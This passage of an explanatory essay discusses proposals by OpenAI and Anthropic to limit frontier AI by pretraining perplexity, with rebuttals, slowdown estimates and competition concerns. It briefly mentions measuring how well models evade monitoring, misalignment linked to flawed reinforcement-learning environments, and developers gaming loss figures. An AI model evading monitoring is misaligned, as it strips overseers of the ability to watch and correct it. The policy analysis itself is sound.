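Developers could also agree not to build systems beyond a certain level until they know how to control them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen.

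To calculate perplexity, take the probability P that the model gave to each correct next token. The loss is the average of −ln P, and

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one in three lowers the loss to 1.10 and the perplexity to 3. A limit would forbid developers from going below a set loss or perplexity.

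Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into a broader proposal on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but also praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

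OpenAI says that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Without those details, each developer's original incentive to skip tests is also an incentive to cheat on the agreement.

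OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that these figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Sharing them might ease the pressure to race if developers are overestimating each other. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which publishing capabilities lowers the risk, except when the race is highly competitive and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

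### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code, which can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) includes Kaplan's examples and gives scores on a combined measure of capability.

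| OpenAI model | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1's |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3's |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5's |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that assigns zero probability to every word containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but a subtler one, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens, might have a legitimate purpose. Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and data, and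 perhaps retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities.

Kaplan also worries that a limit meant to slow dangerous progress would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

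### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast (margin of error 35% to 75%) as they did for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, progress that would normally take a year would take almost two.

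Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models. The result also covers a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move researchers and computing power to other methods, so progress might slow by less than half. Ivanov therefore treats halving as the most a limit could achieve.

Developers would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they weren't allowed to use. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly thanks to AI. If a developer saved up these methods until the limit ended, its next model could improve very suddenly. A thief or a departing employee could pass the methods to a company that hadn't agreed to the limit.

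Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, provided a reasonable third party enforces it. Most ways of slowing AI let unused progress build up, and the delay gives safety researchers more time. They would prefer a version that also limits research on pretraining methods, and they expect developers could fix loopholes once a first standard existed. Their case depends on the next version arriving before someone builds a superhuman AI researcher by post-training alone, which they consider plausible.

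### Developers outside an agreement

An agreement between American companies wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and slowing down could let outsiders catch up. Suppose outsiders are six months behind and continue at full speed, while the companies in the agreement progress 52% as fast as before. The gap closes by 0.48 months every month, so it disappears after

6/(1 − 0.52) = 12.5 months.

With Ivanov's margin of error, that becomes nine months to two years. Outsiders also learn from the leaders by copying their methods and training on their models' answers, so if the leaders slowed down, the outsiders would probably slow down too, and the gap would last longer. The leading companies can use the time their lead gives them for safety work, but they can use it only once.

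Amodei therefore wants democratic countries to coordinate first and then seek an agreement with China, while keeping limits on chip exports. He still opposes a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Condon reports that Trump also ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States is ahead. Each side can use the other as a reason not to slow down, as the two developers did in the first example.

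Open-weight models are harder to include in an agreement because nobody can recall them after release. If a government tightened its rules, people could keep using models they had already downloaded and remove the models' safety training. Regulators could still require tests before release, or require cloud companies to check what customers run. But an agreement among the leading firms can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability, and the delay is useful mainly if defenders use it to repair software or prepare for biological attacks.

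### Whether costly rules protect large companies

Large developers can afford to follow rules that would bankrupt small ones. In an earlier example, the same fixed safety work cost 3% of a large project and 52% of a small one. The EU's maximum fine also falls harder on small companies, since it is at least €15 million, which is three-quarters of a year's revenue for a company with annual sales of €20 million.

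Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small companies, as California and New York do. An exemption leaves a gap if a small company can build or modify a dangerous model, so a threshold based on what the model can do would make more sense than one based on revenue alone. But someone would have to test the model to find out whether the rules apply.

A capability limit stops the leading companies from advancing while others catch up, whereas expensive paperwork protects leaders from followers. But the limit also prevents a challenger from overtaking the leaders with a much better model, and it lets every leading company spend less on its next one. To customers, this would look much like an agreement among rivals not to improve their products. That is one reason antitrust law matters here, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

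In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company that is winning set the pace. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, his proposal could still benefit Anthropic's shareholders.

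In the first example, both developers would make more money under a binding rule, but the rule would also spare everyone else an expected $20 billion of harm. The developers' financial interest is therefore a good reason for someone else to choose and enforce the limit, but not a good reason to have no limit.
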